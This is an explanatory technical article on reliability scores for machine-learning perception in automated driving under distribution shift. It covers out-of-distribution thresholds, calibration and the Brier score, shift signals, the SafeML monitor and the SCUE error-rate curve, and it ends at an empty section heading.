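# Context-dependent reliability scores for machine-learning predictions under distribution shift

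## What a reliability score claims and why a fixed threshold falls short

A reliability score is a number from 0 to 1 that accompanies a machine-learning model's prediction and estimates the probability that the prediction is correct in the present conditions. Engineers want this estimate because a model learns from a limited set of examples, and its accuracy on similar examples becomes a poor guide once the inputs change. Such a change, which can come from bad weather, a new camera or a new country, is called distribution shift. The usual safeguard is a monitor that accepts or rejects each input at one fixed threshold. A score keeps more of the information and leaves the decision about a doubtful prediction to a separate rule, which can consider the consequences of an error.

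In an automated car, the perception system (usually a set of deep neural networks) turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of nearby objects and their positions. The car plans its path from that list, so omitting an object can be fatal. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, recall the 2018 collision in which an automated Uber vehicle failed to correctly detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle, and killed her.

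### A pedestrian detector in fog

A car might use a detector to find people in camera images. For each person it finds, the detector outputs a box and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Its developers trained it mostly on images taken on clear days, and now the car drives into fog.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime frames from the driving dataset BDD100K, then tested them without any adaptation on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from a second dataset, ACDC. YOLO11m had the best overall accuracy of the five in clear weather. Its recall on people, the share of people in the images that it found, was 0.55 in clear weather, 0.45 in fog and 0.36 at night. Its precision, the share of its "person" boxes that really held a person, hardly changed, at 0.75, 0.72 and 0.74. In fog and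 at night, the model missed more people, but its "person" boxes were about as trustworthy as in clear weather.

The clear and foggy images come from different datasets, so part of the drop may reflect different streets, cameras or labelling habits rather than the fog. The fog set also contains only 238 people. Still, the drop is in the expected direction, and the split between recall and precision will matter below.

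### Kinds of shift

Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the right answer. The training data follow some joint distribution $p(x,y)$, and distribution shift means that the data in use follow a different one. The textbook kinds differ in which part of the distribution moves:

- Covariate shift: $p(x)$ changes and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The images look different, but any given image still has the same right answer.
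- Label shift: $p(y)$ changes and $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. A car that starts to drive past a school at closing time meets more frames with pedestrians in them, and the pedestrians look as they always did.
- Concept shift: $p(y\mid x)$ changes. If the developers decide that a person on an electric scooter now counts as a pedestrian, the same image has a new right answer.

Fog is a standard example of covariate shift, but it fits the definition only loosely. A pale smudge that is nearly always a wall in clear weather may well be a person in fog, in which case $p(y\mid x)$ has changed as well as $p(x)$.

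Papers on perception often add semantic shift, but they define it differently. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for known kinds of object with unusual attributes or in unusual surroundings, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer footage. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for objects of a class that the model never learned, which Ferreira's group calls novelty.

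### The accept-or-reject rule

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. The standard method, as Li and colleagues describe it, computes a single number for each input, called a shift signal, and compares it with a threshold. This signal may come from the model's confidence or from the distance between the model's internal features for the input and those for the training data.

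To set the threshold, the developer usually runs the monitor on familiar images and picks the value that lets most of them through. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives the common version as a formula. With a signal $S$ that is larger for stranger inputs, the threshold is

$$\tau = \inf\{t : \Pr(S \le t \mid \text{familiar}) \ge 0.95\},$$

and the system accepts an input when $S \le \tau$. The acceptance rate on familiar inputs is then 95% by construction. To compare monitors, researchers report the share of unfamiliar inputs that still get through at this setting, $\Pr(S \le \tau \mid \text{unfamiliar})$; *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same operating point. Other cut-offs are possible. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built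 a monitor for a system that finds the runway during a landing. It measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges of each image, and flags the image if any one of the four lies beyond an extreme quantile, for instance 1%, of its training distribution.

A system that rejects a prediction needs a fallback. Yatbaz and colleagues describe two. In Level 3 automation, where a human driver stands by, the alert can hand control back to the driver. In Level 4, where no driver stands by, it can trigger a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

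The developer sets $\tau$ using familiar images and their signals, without having to check whether the model's predictions on those images were correct. A 5% rejection rate on familiar input is also high for a car. At ten frames a second, it averages one rejection every two seconds on familiar roads. A looser threshold would reduce these rejections but let more unfamiliar inputs through. Three other faults remain wherever the threshold is set.

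A fixed threshold discards information about how far the data have shifted. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test images of CIFAR10, a benchmark of small pictures of animals and vehicles, in steps. A network that labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly got 80.4% at brightness factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4. If the developer sets the threshold just above the original brightness, the system rejects images that the network labels correctly 80% of the time. If the threshold is just above factor 2, the system treats images with a 20% error rate the same as images with a 6% error rate. This loss was one reason why Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, changed SafeML, a monitor that compares a batch of incoming data with the training data, to return a continuous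 value instead of a yes or a no.

The same signal can also correspond to different error rates in different conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) shows this for the threshold on a detector's own confidence. The goal was to miss at most 20% of the objects in DAWN, a set of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. A single threshold for all four conditions missed 25.1% of the objects in fog, and it exceeded the 20% limit there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each condition, the miss rate stayed between 18.8% and 19.4% in all four. Error rates can also differ between types of object within one condition. In the fog images of Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m's recall on cars was 0.76, the same as in clear weather, while its recall on people fell by ten points. A monitor that evaluates the whole image produces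 only one signal for both.

Even with separate thresholds, Taylor and colleagues could meet the 20% limit on night images from BDD100K only by accepting between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for any driving system to use. Their method also requires weather information at run time, and the camera-based weather estimators they tried did not isolate fog.

Finally, a fixed threshold does not account for the stakes. Taylor and colleagues point out that a false alarm may cause an unnecessary slowdown, while a missed pedestrian may lead to a collision, and nothing at run time shows that the miss occurred. A 5% chance of missing someone is also more dangerous at 50 km/h outside a school than at walking pace in an empty car park, but a fixed threshold treats both the same.

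The case for a fixed threshold is its simplicity, which Ferreira and colleagues count among the key characteristics of a safety monitor because it keeps the monitor itself dependable. A system that works with scores also needs a threshold somewhere, because it must eventually decide whether the car brakes. But the accept-or-reject rule applies its threshold to the raw signal, before anyone has related the signal to errors or the errors to their consequences.

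### What the score claims

Let $F$ be 1 if a particular failure happens and 0 if it does not. Write $x$ for the input, as before, and $c$ for the context. The reliability score is an estimate of

$$r(x,c) = \Pr(F = 0 \mid X = x,\ C = c),$$

and the error probability is $1 - r(x,c)$. A score of 0.98 for a foggy frame means that, among frames like this one in fog like this, the failure should occur about twice in a hundred.

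The definition of a reliability score is incomplete until it specifies what counts as a failure. In the fog experiment, the probability that a detector's box did not hold a person was about 25% in clear weather and 28% in fog, while the probability that the detector overlooked a person was 45% in clear weather and 55% in fog. A score for boxes would therefore have changed little as the car entered the fog, and it could not have covered people who had no box. For a car, a more useful failure to predict might be "at least one pedestrian within 40 metres is missing from the output for this frame", which applies to every frame, whether or not it contains a box.

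A reliability score also depends on which frames count as "frames like this one". A fixed model is either right or wrong on one exact image, so an error frequency can only be measured over a group of images. In practice, the developer groups frames that share a shift signal or a few measured qualities and counts the errors in each group. One frame can have a score of 0.89 as a member of "all frames" and 0.80 as a member of "foggy frames". Both scores can be correct, but the second is more useful to a car in fog.

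The context includes conditions, such as fog or darkness, that change how often the model errs, and stakes, such as a school zone, that change how much harm an error does. Only the conditions should affect the score. Farhad and colleagues suggest that a continuous value would allow a different acceptance threshold in each environment, but they also speak of making a pedestrian detector's uncertainty "more sensitive" near schools. It is better to change the threshold and leave the uncertainty alone, because a score lowered out of caution no longer estimates a frequency, and nobody can check it by counting errors. Some features are both conditions and stakes. Speed, for example, blurs the image and lengthens the stopping distance, so it can change both the probability of an error and the harm it does.

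The score also presupposes limits on where the model should run. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which an automated system is meant to work. Scope compliance is whether the model is being used within the circumstances for which its developers built and tested it. The ODD is a specification, and the training data may not match it. Dario and colleagues took their ODD to be clear daylight and a given range of approach positions and angles, and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in their runway dataset met the limits on position and angle. The reverse mismatch is more worrying for a car, because its ODD can include fog even when the training images contain almost none.

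*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) puts scope compliance into an inequality. If $q$ is the probability that the system is outside its scope, then

$$\Pr(F = 1) \le \Pr(F = 1 \mid \text{in scope})\,(1 - q) + q.$$

The example there is a stop-sign recogniser built for German roads that may end up being used in France. Testers can measure how often it fails in scope, and fleet data can give an estimate of $q$. The failure rate outside the scope cannot be estimated, so the inequality counts every out-of-scope use as a failure. With a 2% failure rate in scope and $q$ at 1%, the bound is 2.98%, about a third of which comes from out-of-scope use.

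### Unfamiliar, wrong, harmful

Discussions of monitors often merge the questions of whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the prediction is wrong, and whether the error would do harm. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

Guérin and colleagues tested how well detecting unfamiliar images works as a way to detect errors. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they could do because they knew which images came from the familiar test set, and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch. They did this for 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks. Objects of classes the network had never learned should be the easy case, since every prediction on them is wrong. Even there, in the median experiment, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. It did worse with blurred or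 brightened images, where it also rejected many correct predictions. These shares depend on how many familiar and unfamiliar images are in the test, and the images came from benchmarks, not road scenes. The problem still applies more widely, because a detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar inputs will miss any errors the network makes on familiar ones.

Real detectors are also imperfect at the stated job. Li and colleagues argue that most of them can't be perfect, because they rely on a model whose training did not require it to learn the relevant differences. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. A monitor based on feature distance ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image with probability 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. The network's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats. In their account, such monitors measure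 uncertainty about the label or how unusual the model's internal features look, and neither is the same as whether the input comes from another distribution.

One response, which Guérin and colleagues recommended in 2022, is to disregard unfamiliarity and judge monitors only by the errors they catch. Dario and colleagues, three of whom worked on the 2022 paper, now keep separate monitors for use outside the ODD, for unfamiliar input within it, and for signs of error in the model itself. Keeping these separate seems right for a reliability score too. Unfamiliarity is useful evidence about error because a car can measure it without knowing the right answer.

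Shift signals also can't show how much harm an error would cause. The detector may miss a pedestrian on the far side of a barrier or one in the lane ahead, and the image can be equally foggy in both cases.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A score meant as a probability can be checked by counting how often predictions with that score are right. If the scores are calibrated, nine in ten predictions with a score of 0.9 are right. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Mahin and colleagues compute it by sorting detections into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. For YOLO11m, the error was 0.021 in clear weather, 0.019 in fog and 0.014 at night. Its calibration looked slightly better at night even though it found far fewer people. This is possible because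 the error is computed only from detections, so people the detector missed are not counted. DETR, another of the five detectors, had much higher errors of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night.

A second limitation of calibration is that a score can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing reliable predictions from unreliable ones. Suppose a detector makes 2 errors in 100 clear frames and 20 in 100 foggy frames, for an overall error rate of 11%. A score that assigns every frame an error probability of 0.11 is perfectly calibrated. A score that assigns 0.02 to the clear frames and 0.20 to the foggy ones is also perfectly calibrated, but only this score helps decide when to slow down.

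The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, tells them apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated error probability $e_i$ and what happened, $f_i$, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(e_i - f_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Group the frames by their stated probability, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ frames, a stated probability $e_k$ and an observed error rate $\bar f_k$, and let $\bar f$ be the error rate overall. The Brier score then splits exactly into three parts:

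$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{variance}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(e_k-\bar f_k)^2}_{\text{unreliability}}.$$

Variance depends only on how often the model errs, so no choice of score can change it. Resolution is large when the groups have very different error rates. Unreliability is the failure of calibration, and it is zero for a calibrated score. Here are the two scores from the example, with two uncalibrated ones for comparison:

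| Error probability (clear / fog) | Variance | Resolution | Unreliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.0979 | 0 | 0 | 0.0979 |
| 0.02 / 0.20 | 0.0979 | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.0898 |
| 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.0979 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.1060 |
| 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.0979 | 0.0081 | 0.0055 | 0.0953 |

The third row is what a developer gets by measuring the error rate on clear days and assuming that it holds in fog. The last row is poorly calibrated, with the error rate in fog set at half its true value, but it has a better Brier score than the calibrated constant in the first row because it separates fog from clear weather. A safety engineer might still prefer the constant, since the last row underestimates the error rate in fog, where the errors are concentrated. The Brier score gives every frame the same weight and doesn't account for the consequences of errors.

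The calibrated constant is also calibrated only for this mix of weather, which is its main weakness under distribution shift. If nine frames in ten are foggy, the overall error rate rises to 18.2%, and 0.11 is far too low. The pair 0.02 and 0.20 stays calibrated through that change as long as the error rates within clear weather and within fog stay the same. Those rates may also change. For example, fog thicker than any in the 100 counted frames could push the error rate well above 0.20. Even the clear-weather figure is uncertain, because 2 errors in 100 frames give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7%.

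## Signals that the input has moved away from the training data

A car can measure two kinds of shift signals while driving. Per-input signals give one number for each frame, while batch signals give one number for a window of recent frames by comparing them with the training set.

### Signals from a single frame

Most per-input signals come from the last stages of the network. A classifier turns an image into a list of internal features, $h$. It then computes a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. In this table, a larger signal value always means the input is less like the training data, though papers often use the opposite sign.

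| Signal | Formula | What it needs at runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | $1-\max_k p_k$ | The model's normal output |
| Energy | $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ | The logits |
| Feature distance (Mahalanobis) | $\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$ | The features, plus stored class means $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ |
| Reconstruction error | $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ | A second network that rebuilds the image as $\hat x$ |
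| Ensemble disagreement | $H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$ | $M$ models, or $M$ passes through one model with random variation |

Softmax confidence requires no extra computation, and Li and colleagues note that it tends to perform about as well as more elaborate methods, even on difficult benchmarks. However, it depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (8, 2, 1) and (4, −2, −3) both give the top class a probability of 0.997, while their energies are about −8 and −4. Energy also reflects the overall size of the logits, which may be smaller when an image resembles none of the known classes.

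The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from a class mean, scaled by the spread of the training features. For a single feature that is 2 away from the mean, the squared distance is 4 if the standard deviation is 1, and 0.25 if it is 4. Another signal is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Because the network is trained only on the training images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. Cai and Koutsoukos used a monitor of this kind in 2020 to detect abnormal rain in simulation.

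For ensemble disagreement, $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and $\bar p$ is the average of the members' probabilities. Suppose one of two models gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325. The disagreement is the difference, 0.368, and it suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. If both models had given 0.5, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. In that case, the predictions suggest an ambiguous image.

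These formulas suit a classifier. An object detector produces confidence and energy scores only for the boxes it predicts, while feature distance and reconstruction error can cover the whole frame.

### SafeML, step by step

SafeML is a batch monitor that Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists applications in intrusion detection, driving, robotics and the inspection of wind turbine blades by drone, and notes that the German standard DIN SPEC 92005 cites the method. The early versions left the user to guess how many inputs to collect and how large a distance to tolerate. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, proposed a way to set both. The procedure runs as follows:

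1. Extract features. Raw pixels work poorly, because a single pixel says little about an image. For traffic signs, Farhad and colleagues took 100 outputs from the network's last layer in their 2023 paper. They reduced these to 11 with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most, and kept at least 85% of the variance.
2. Build empirical distribution functions. For each feature, $F(t)$ is the share of training examples with a value of at most $t$. At runtime the monitor collects a window of $n$ inputs and computes the same function, $G(t)$, for the window. The original workflow also does this separately for each class, sorting the new inputs by the model's own predictions.
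3. Compute a distance between $F$ and $G$ for each feature, and average over the features.
4. Compare the average with a threshold. Below it, the system trusts the model. Slightly above it, the system collects more data, and far above it, the system takes some other action, such as calling a human operator.

None of this requires labels at runtime. It also doesn't require access to the model, unless the features come from the model's last layer, as they do for the traffic signs.

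The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two functions. Take a feature with training values 1, 2, 3, 4 and window values 3, 4, 5, 6:

| $t$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F(t)$, training | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $G(t)$, window | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The distance is 0.5. SafeML also offers other distances, which use more of the gap than its maximum. With $H$ for the distribution function of both samples pooled, and leaving out factors that depend on sample size, they are

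$$\text{Cramér–von Mises: } \int (F-G)^2\,dH, \qquad \text{Anderson–Darling: } \int \frac{(F-G)^2}{H(1-H)}\,dH, \qquad \text{Wasserstein: } \int |F-G|\,dt.$$

The Anderson-Darling statistic gives extra weight to the tails, where $H(1-H)$ is small. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values have moved, which is 2 in the example. If the window held 5, 6, 7, 8 instead, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would reach its maximum of 1 and the Wasserstein distance would be 4. If it held 105, 106, 107, 108, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would still be 1, but the Wasserstein distance would be 104.

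Averaging over features can hide a large shift in one of them, as Farhad and colleagues acknowledge. If one of 11 features has a distance of 0.5 and the other ten each have 0.05, the average is only 0.09. Comparing features one at a time also misses changes in the relationships between them. If the correlation between two features reverses but each keeps exactly the same distribution, all of these distances would be zero.

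The 2023 paper added the Epps-Singleton test, which compares characteristic functions instead of distribution functions. The characteristic function of a feature $X$ is

$$\varphi(t)=E[e^{itX}]=E[\cos tX]+i\,E[\sin tX],$$

so estimating it from a sample only takes averages of cosines and sines. The test uses two values of $t$, 0.4 and 0.8, after scaling the data by their spread. This gives four averages per sample. (Without the scaling, the average cosine at $t=0.4$ is 0.49 for the values 1 to 4 and −0.21 for 3 to 6.) The test statistic is the squared difference between the two sets of averages, weighted by the inverse of their covariance. For large samples from the same distribution, it follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, so a p-value comes straight from a formula. SafeML's other distances needed repeated resampling to get one. The hope of needing fewer inputs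 did not come true, and the Epps-Singleton version was not among the best performers in the evaluation.

### How long the window has to be

A distance of 0.5 between two samples of four is very weak evidence of a shift, because samples of that size from the same continuous distribution are at least that far apart about 77% of the time. With a large training set and without a shift, the distance exceeds about 0.19 only 5% of the time for a window of 50. For a window of 120, that threshold is about 0.12.

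Power analysis turns this into a choice of window size. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. For a t-test, which compares the means of two equally large samples, the required size is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, $1-\beta$ is the power, each $z$ is a quantile of the standard normal distribution and $d$ is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. At a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a difference of half a standard deviation needs about 63 inputs in each sample, and half that difference needs four times as many.

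In 2022, Farhad and colleagues used power analysis to choose a sample size for synthetic data from the driving simulator CARLA, where a model classified a simulated driver as safe, moderate or dangerous. The largest sample size from the analysis was 91. They multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.3 and settled on 120, which matched their batches of four seconds at 30 frames a second.

The 2023 paper replaced the t-test with a bootstrap, a method of repeated random sampling that does not assume a particular distribution. Each trial draws equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions and measures how far each group lies from the training data. The trial succeeds if the correct group's distance is below the test's critical value and the wrong group's is above it. The share of successful trials estimates the power at that sample size. On the same driving data, this method gave a sample size of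 140. Farhad and colleagues treat its closeness to 120 as validation, but the 120 already includes a 30% margin, and 140 is more than 50% larger than the original 91. For traffic signs, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Anderson-Darling and Epps-Singleton tests gave the same sample size, and the evaluation used windows of 50.

The longer the window, the farther a car travels before it fills with new frames. At ten frames a second, a 50-frame window takes 5 seconds to fill, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 69 metres in that time. It covers 167 metres with a window of 120 frames and 194 metres with one of 140. The signal begins to rise before the window has filled. One second after the car enters fog, 10 of the frames in a 50-frame window are foggy, and the underlying gap is about a fifth of its eventual size. A single strange frame, such as one showing an overturned truck, can move $G$ by at most 0.02.

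The calculation also assumes that wrong predictions occur together, because the bootstrap tests groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong. If the model gets only a fifth of the frames in a window wrong, the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size. Sampling noise falls only with the square root of $n$, so the window then needs roughly 25 times as many frames: 1,250 instead of 50, or about two minutes of driving.

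A faster camera would fill the window sooner, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the tests assume independent samples. In the extreme case, when a car is waiting at a red light, every frame in the window could have the same value $v$ of some feature. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is then the larger of $F(v)$ and $1-F(v)$, where $F$ is the feature's cumulative distribution function in the training data. This gap is at least 0.5, so the monitor would report a severe shift on an ordinary street. Choosing frames by distance travelled would help, but the window would take longer to fill.

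### Does unfamiliar mean wrong?

In the SafeML experiments, wrong predictions were further from the training set than correct ones. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on the driver data, the average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.019 for correct predictions and 0.083 for wrong ones. For two other classifiers, wrong predictions were about three times as far away as correct ones. The difference remained when Farhad and colleagues compared groups of equal size.

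This evidence is weaker than it looks. To evaluate thresholds, they counted a batch as bad only if every prediction in it was wrong and as good if 80% were right, and left out the batches in between. Even with those batches excluded, the results were much worse for dangerous drivers than for moderate ones. Their traffic-sign network was 99.73% accurate and made too few errors to test the monitor, so they left one class of sign out of its training, which lowered accuracy to 97.5%. Most of the errors then came from that class, whose signs were certain to be misclassified because the network had never been trained on them.

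Guérin and colleagues set out the general distinction formally. The scope of a model $f$ is the set of inputs on which it is correct,

$$D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer. This set changes if the developer retrains the network, while the distribution of the training data stays where it was. As the previous section described, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images missed errors on familiar ones. The same paper also compared six real monitors across 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar images, ranking them once by the unfamiliar images they caught and once by the errors. The rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which rejects any input whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. A developer who picks a monitor from an out-of-distribution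 benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one.

A network can make errors even on its training data, and one of the networks mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. Guérin and colleagues suggest removing such images before fitting the monitor, so that it does not learn to treat them as safe. For a simple version of Outside-the-Box, this raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77 and left precision at 0.68.

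Li and colleagues measured how well the usual signals detect unfamiliar inputs. To see how well any feature-based method could do, they trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real monitor would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with one of the largest available vision models, the classifier rated the familiar image as less familiar than the unfamiliar one in more than 5% of pairs. The feature distances used in practice do worse because they include many irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

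Ensembles have the same problem, because with enough familiar data all the members settle on the same answers, and they disagree less on unfamiliar inputs too. Modelling the training data directly doesn't account for where unfamiliar inputs lie. Suppose familiar values are normally distributed with mean 0 and unfamiliar values with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar values rates −2 as strange as 2, even though the unfamiliar values are centred on 2. It ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar value as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one with probability 0.855. Using $x$ itself as the signal raises this to 0.921, but choosing that signal requires knowing where the unfamiliar values lie.

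Some of these failures matter less for a reliability score. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, show several objects and have more than one defensible label. Networks have low confidence on these photographs, and confidence separates them from images of unknown classes only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because the photographs are familiar, but low confidence on an ambiguous image seems appropriate if the goal is to predict errors. Confident mistakes are harmful on either view, and there were many. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, signals based on the logits also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

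Softmax confidence is good at detecting errors on ordinary images. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested 16 combinations of pretrained network and dataset, using three datasets of photographs and one of retinal scans. Softmax confidence ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one with probability 0.876. The figure for energy was 0.784, which they attribute to the arbitrary scale of the logits in these networks. They also tried checking whether a prediction stays the same under six small changes to the image, such as a two-degree rotation or a slight blur. This reached 0.819 and took 8 to 15 times as much computation. The label mostly flips when the top two logits were already close, which can be seen from the original output.

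### The case for measuring unfamiliarity

Other signals are worth keeping even when confidence predicts errors best, because confidence can fail once the data have shifted. On CIFAR10, the confidence of four networks ranked correct predictions above wrong ones with probability 0.883 on clean images and 0.815 on corrupted ones. In a separate set of 14 networks, average confidence on noisy images exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. On those noisy images, the check with small changes to the image beat the logit margin, the gap between the top two logits, by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most useful change because it removes some of the noise and exposes predictions that depended on it.

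In a harder test, Kalita and Singh deliberately altered images by at most 2/255 of the pixel range to make the same 14 networks fail. The networks were less confident on an altered image than on a clean one with probability 0.37, worse than guessing, because the tampering had made them more confident in the wrong answer. The Mahalanobis distance was larger for the altered image with probability 0.72.

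Some direct evidence also comes from driving. Hell, Hinz and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Perception Reliability in Autonomous Driving*, compared three shift signals with the error of a network that estimates depth. Because depth error is measured on a scale, this comparison can relate stranger frames to larger errors without first setting a threshold for what counts as wrong. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024) reports that a self-driving model trained on images from a game engine became less accurate on images with high colour values. It concludes that the system should stop or hand over to a human when the measured shift passes a certain level. This supports a link between shift and error, but only for a simple change to simulated images. According to Ferreira and colleagues, most tests of detectors for this kind of shift add artificial disturbances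 to images, and the driving studies among them use simulators or artificially altered recordings. Such tests can miss the combined effects of real fog, which changes visible distance, contrast and the behaviour of other drivers at the same time.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more targeted signal, based on the internal features that a landing system's predictions have been shown to depend on. If those features are absent for a new image, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image and the output look normal. This could reduce the problem of irrelevant features, since the monitor would check only the ones that matter to the task. The monitor can't catch wrong predictions made when the right features are present.

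The strongest reason to keep a measure of unfamiliarity is that error predictors learn from labelled examples, and a new kind of shift has none. Kalita and Singh trained a model to predict errors from confidence and the check for small changes. On noisy images, when the training examples included other types of noise, adding the check increased the probability of ranking a correct prediction above a wrong one by 0.067. When the training examples included every kind of corruption except noise, the increase was 0.002. On blurred images, after training on the other kinds of corruption, adding the check lowered this probability by 0.046.

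## Turning a shift signal into an expected error rate

Suppose SafeML measures a distance of 0.3 between a car's last 50 frames and the training set. That distance can't be converted to an error rate until someone has compared distances of that size with the number of mistakes the model makes. Farhad and colleagues added this step in their 2023 paper and named the result the Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate (SCUE). SCUE is the expected share of wrong predictions in the current window of frames, so one minus SCUE is a reliability score for the whole window.

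### Building the curve

The developer starts with a trained model and labelled images that were not in its training set. Some of these must lie outside the model's scope, or the curve would have no data at large distances. Farhad and colleagues suggest corrupting ordinary images with effects such as fog, or leaving one class out of the training and adding it back at this stage. The procedure is then short:

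1. Run the model on the labelled images and separate the correct predictions from the wrong ones.
2. Build $m$ batches of $n$ images whose error rates run evenly from 0 to 1. Batch $i$ takes a share $i/m$ of its images from the correct group and the rest from the wrong group, in shuffled order.
3. Measure the distance $d$ between each batch and the training data.
4. Fit an increasing curve $\varphi(d)$ that predicts a batch's error rate from its distance.
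5. At runtime, measure the distance for the current window and read the expected error rate off the curve.

For the distances that compare distribution functions, a polynomial of degree 2 fitted well enough, and higher degrees reduced the fitting error too little to justify the extra complexity. The Epps-Singleton statistic needed another shape, $a\log(d+b)+c$. Beyond the smallest and largest distances in the calibration batches, $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$, SCUE uses fixed values:

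$$f(d)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d<d_{\min}\\ 1 & \text{if } d>d_{\max}\\ \varphi(d) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(The paper prints the condition for 0 as $d>d_{\min}$. This is a slip, since the sentence before the formula describes the rule given here.)

In an invented example, batches at distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 have error rates of 0, 0.4 and 1. The parabola through these points is $\varphi(d)=2.5d^2+d-0.125$. A window at distance 0.4 has an expected error rate of 0.675 and a reliability score of 0.325. A window at distance 0.6 is beyond the calibration data and has an expected error rate of 1.

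A parabola fitted by ordinary least squares may not rise everywhere between $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$, so the developer has to check that its slope stays positive over that range. The estimate can also jump at $d_{\max}$. If the fitted curve only reaches 0.8 there, a slightly larger distance raises the estimate to 1.

The published figures for the Epps-Singleton fit are inconsistent. Farhad and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.331 and an $R^2$ of 0.81 for the logarithmic curve. But if error rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for every batch gives a root-mean-square error of 0.289. A fit with an error of 0.331 would be worse than that guess, and its $R^2$ would be negative. At least one of the figures must be wrong or refer to a different scale.

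### The traffic-sign test

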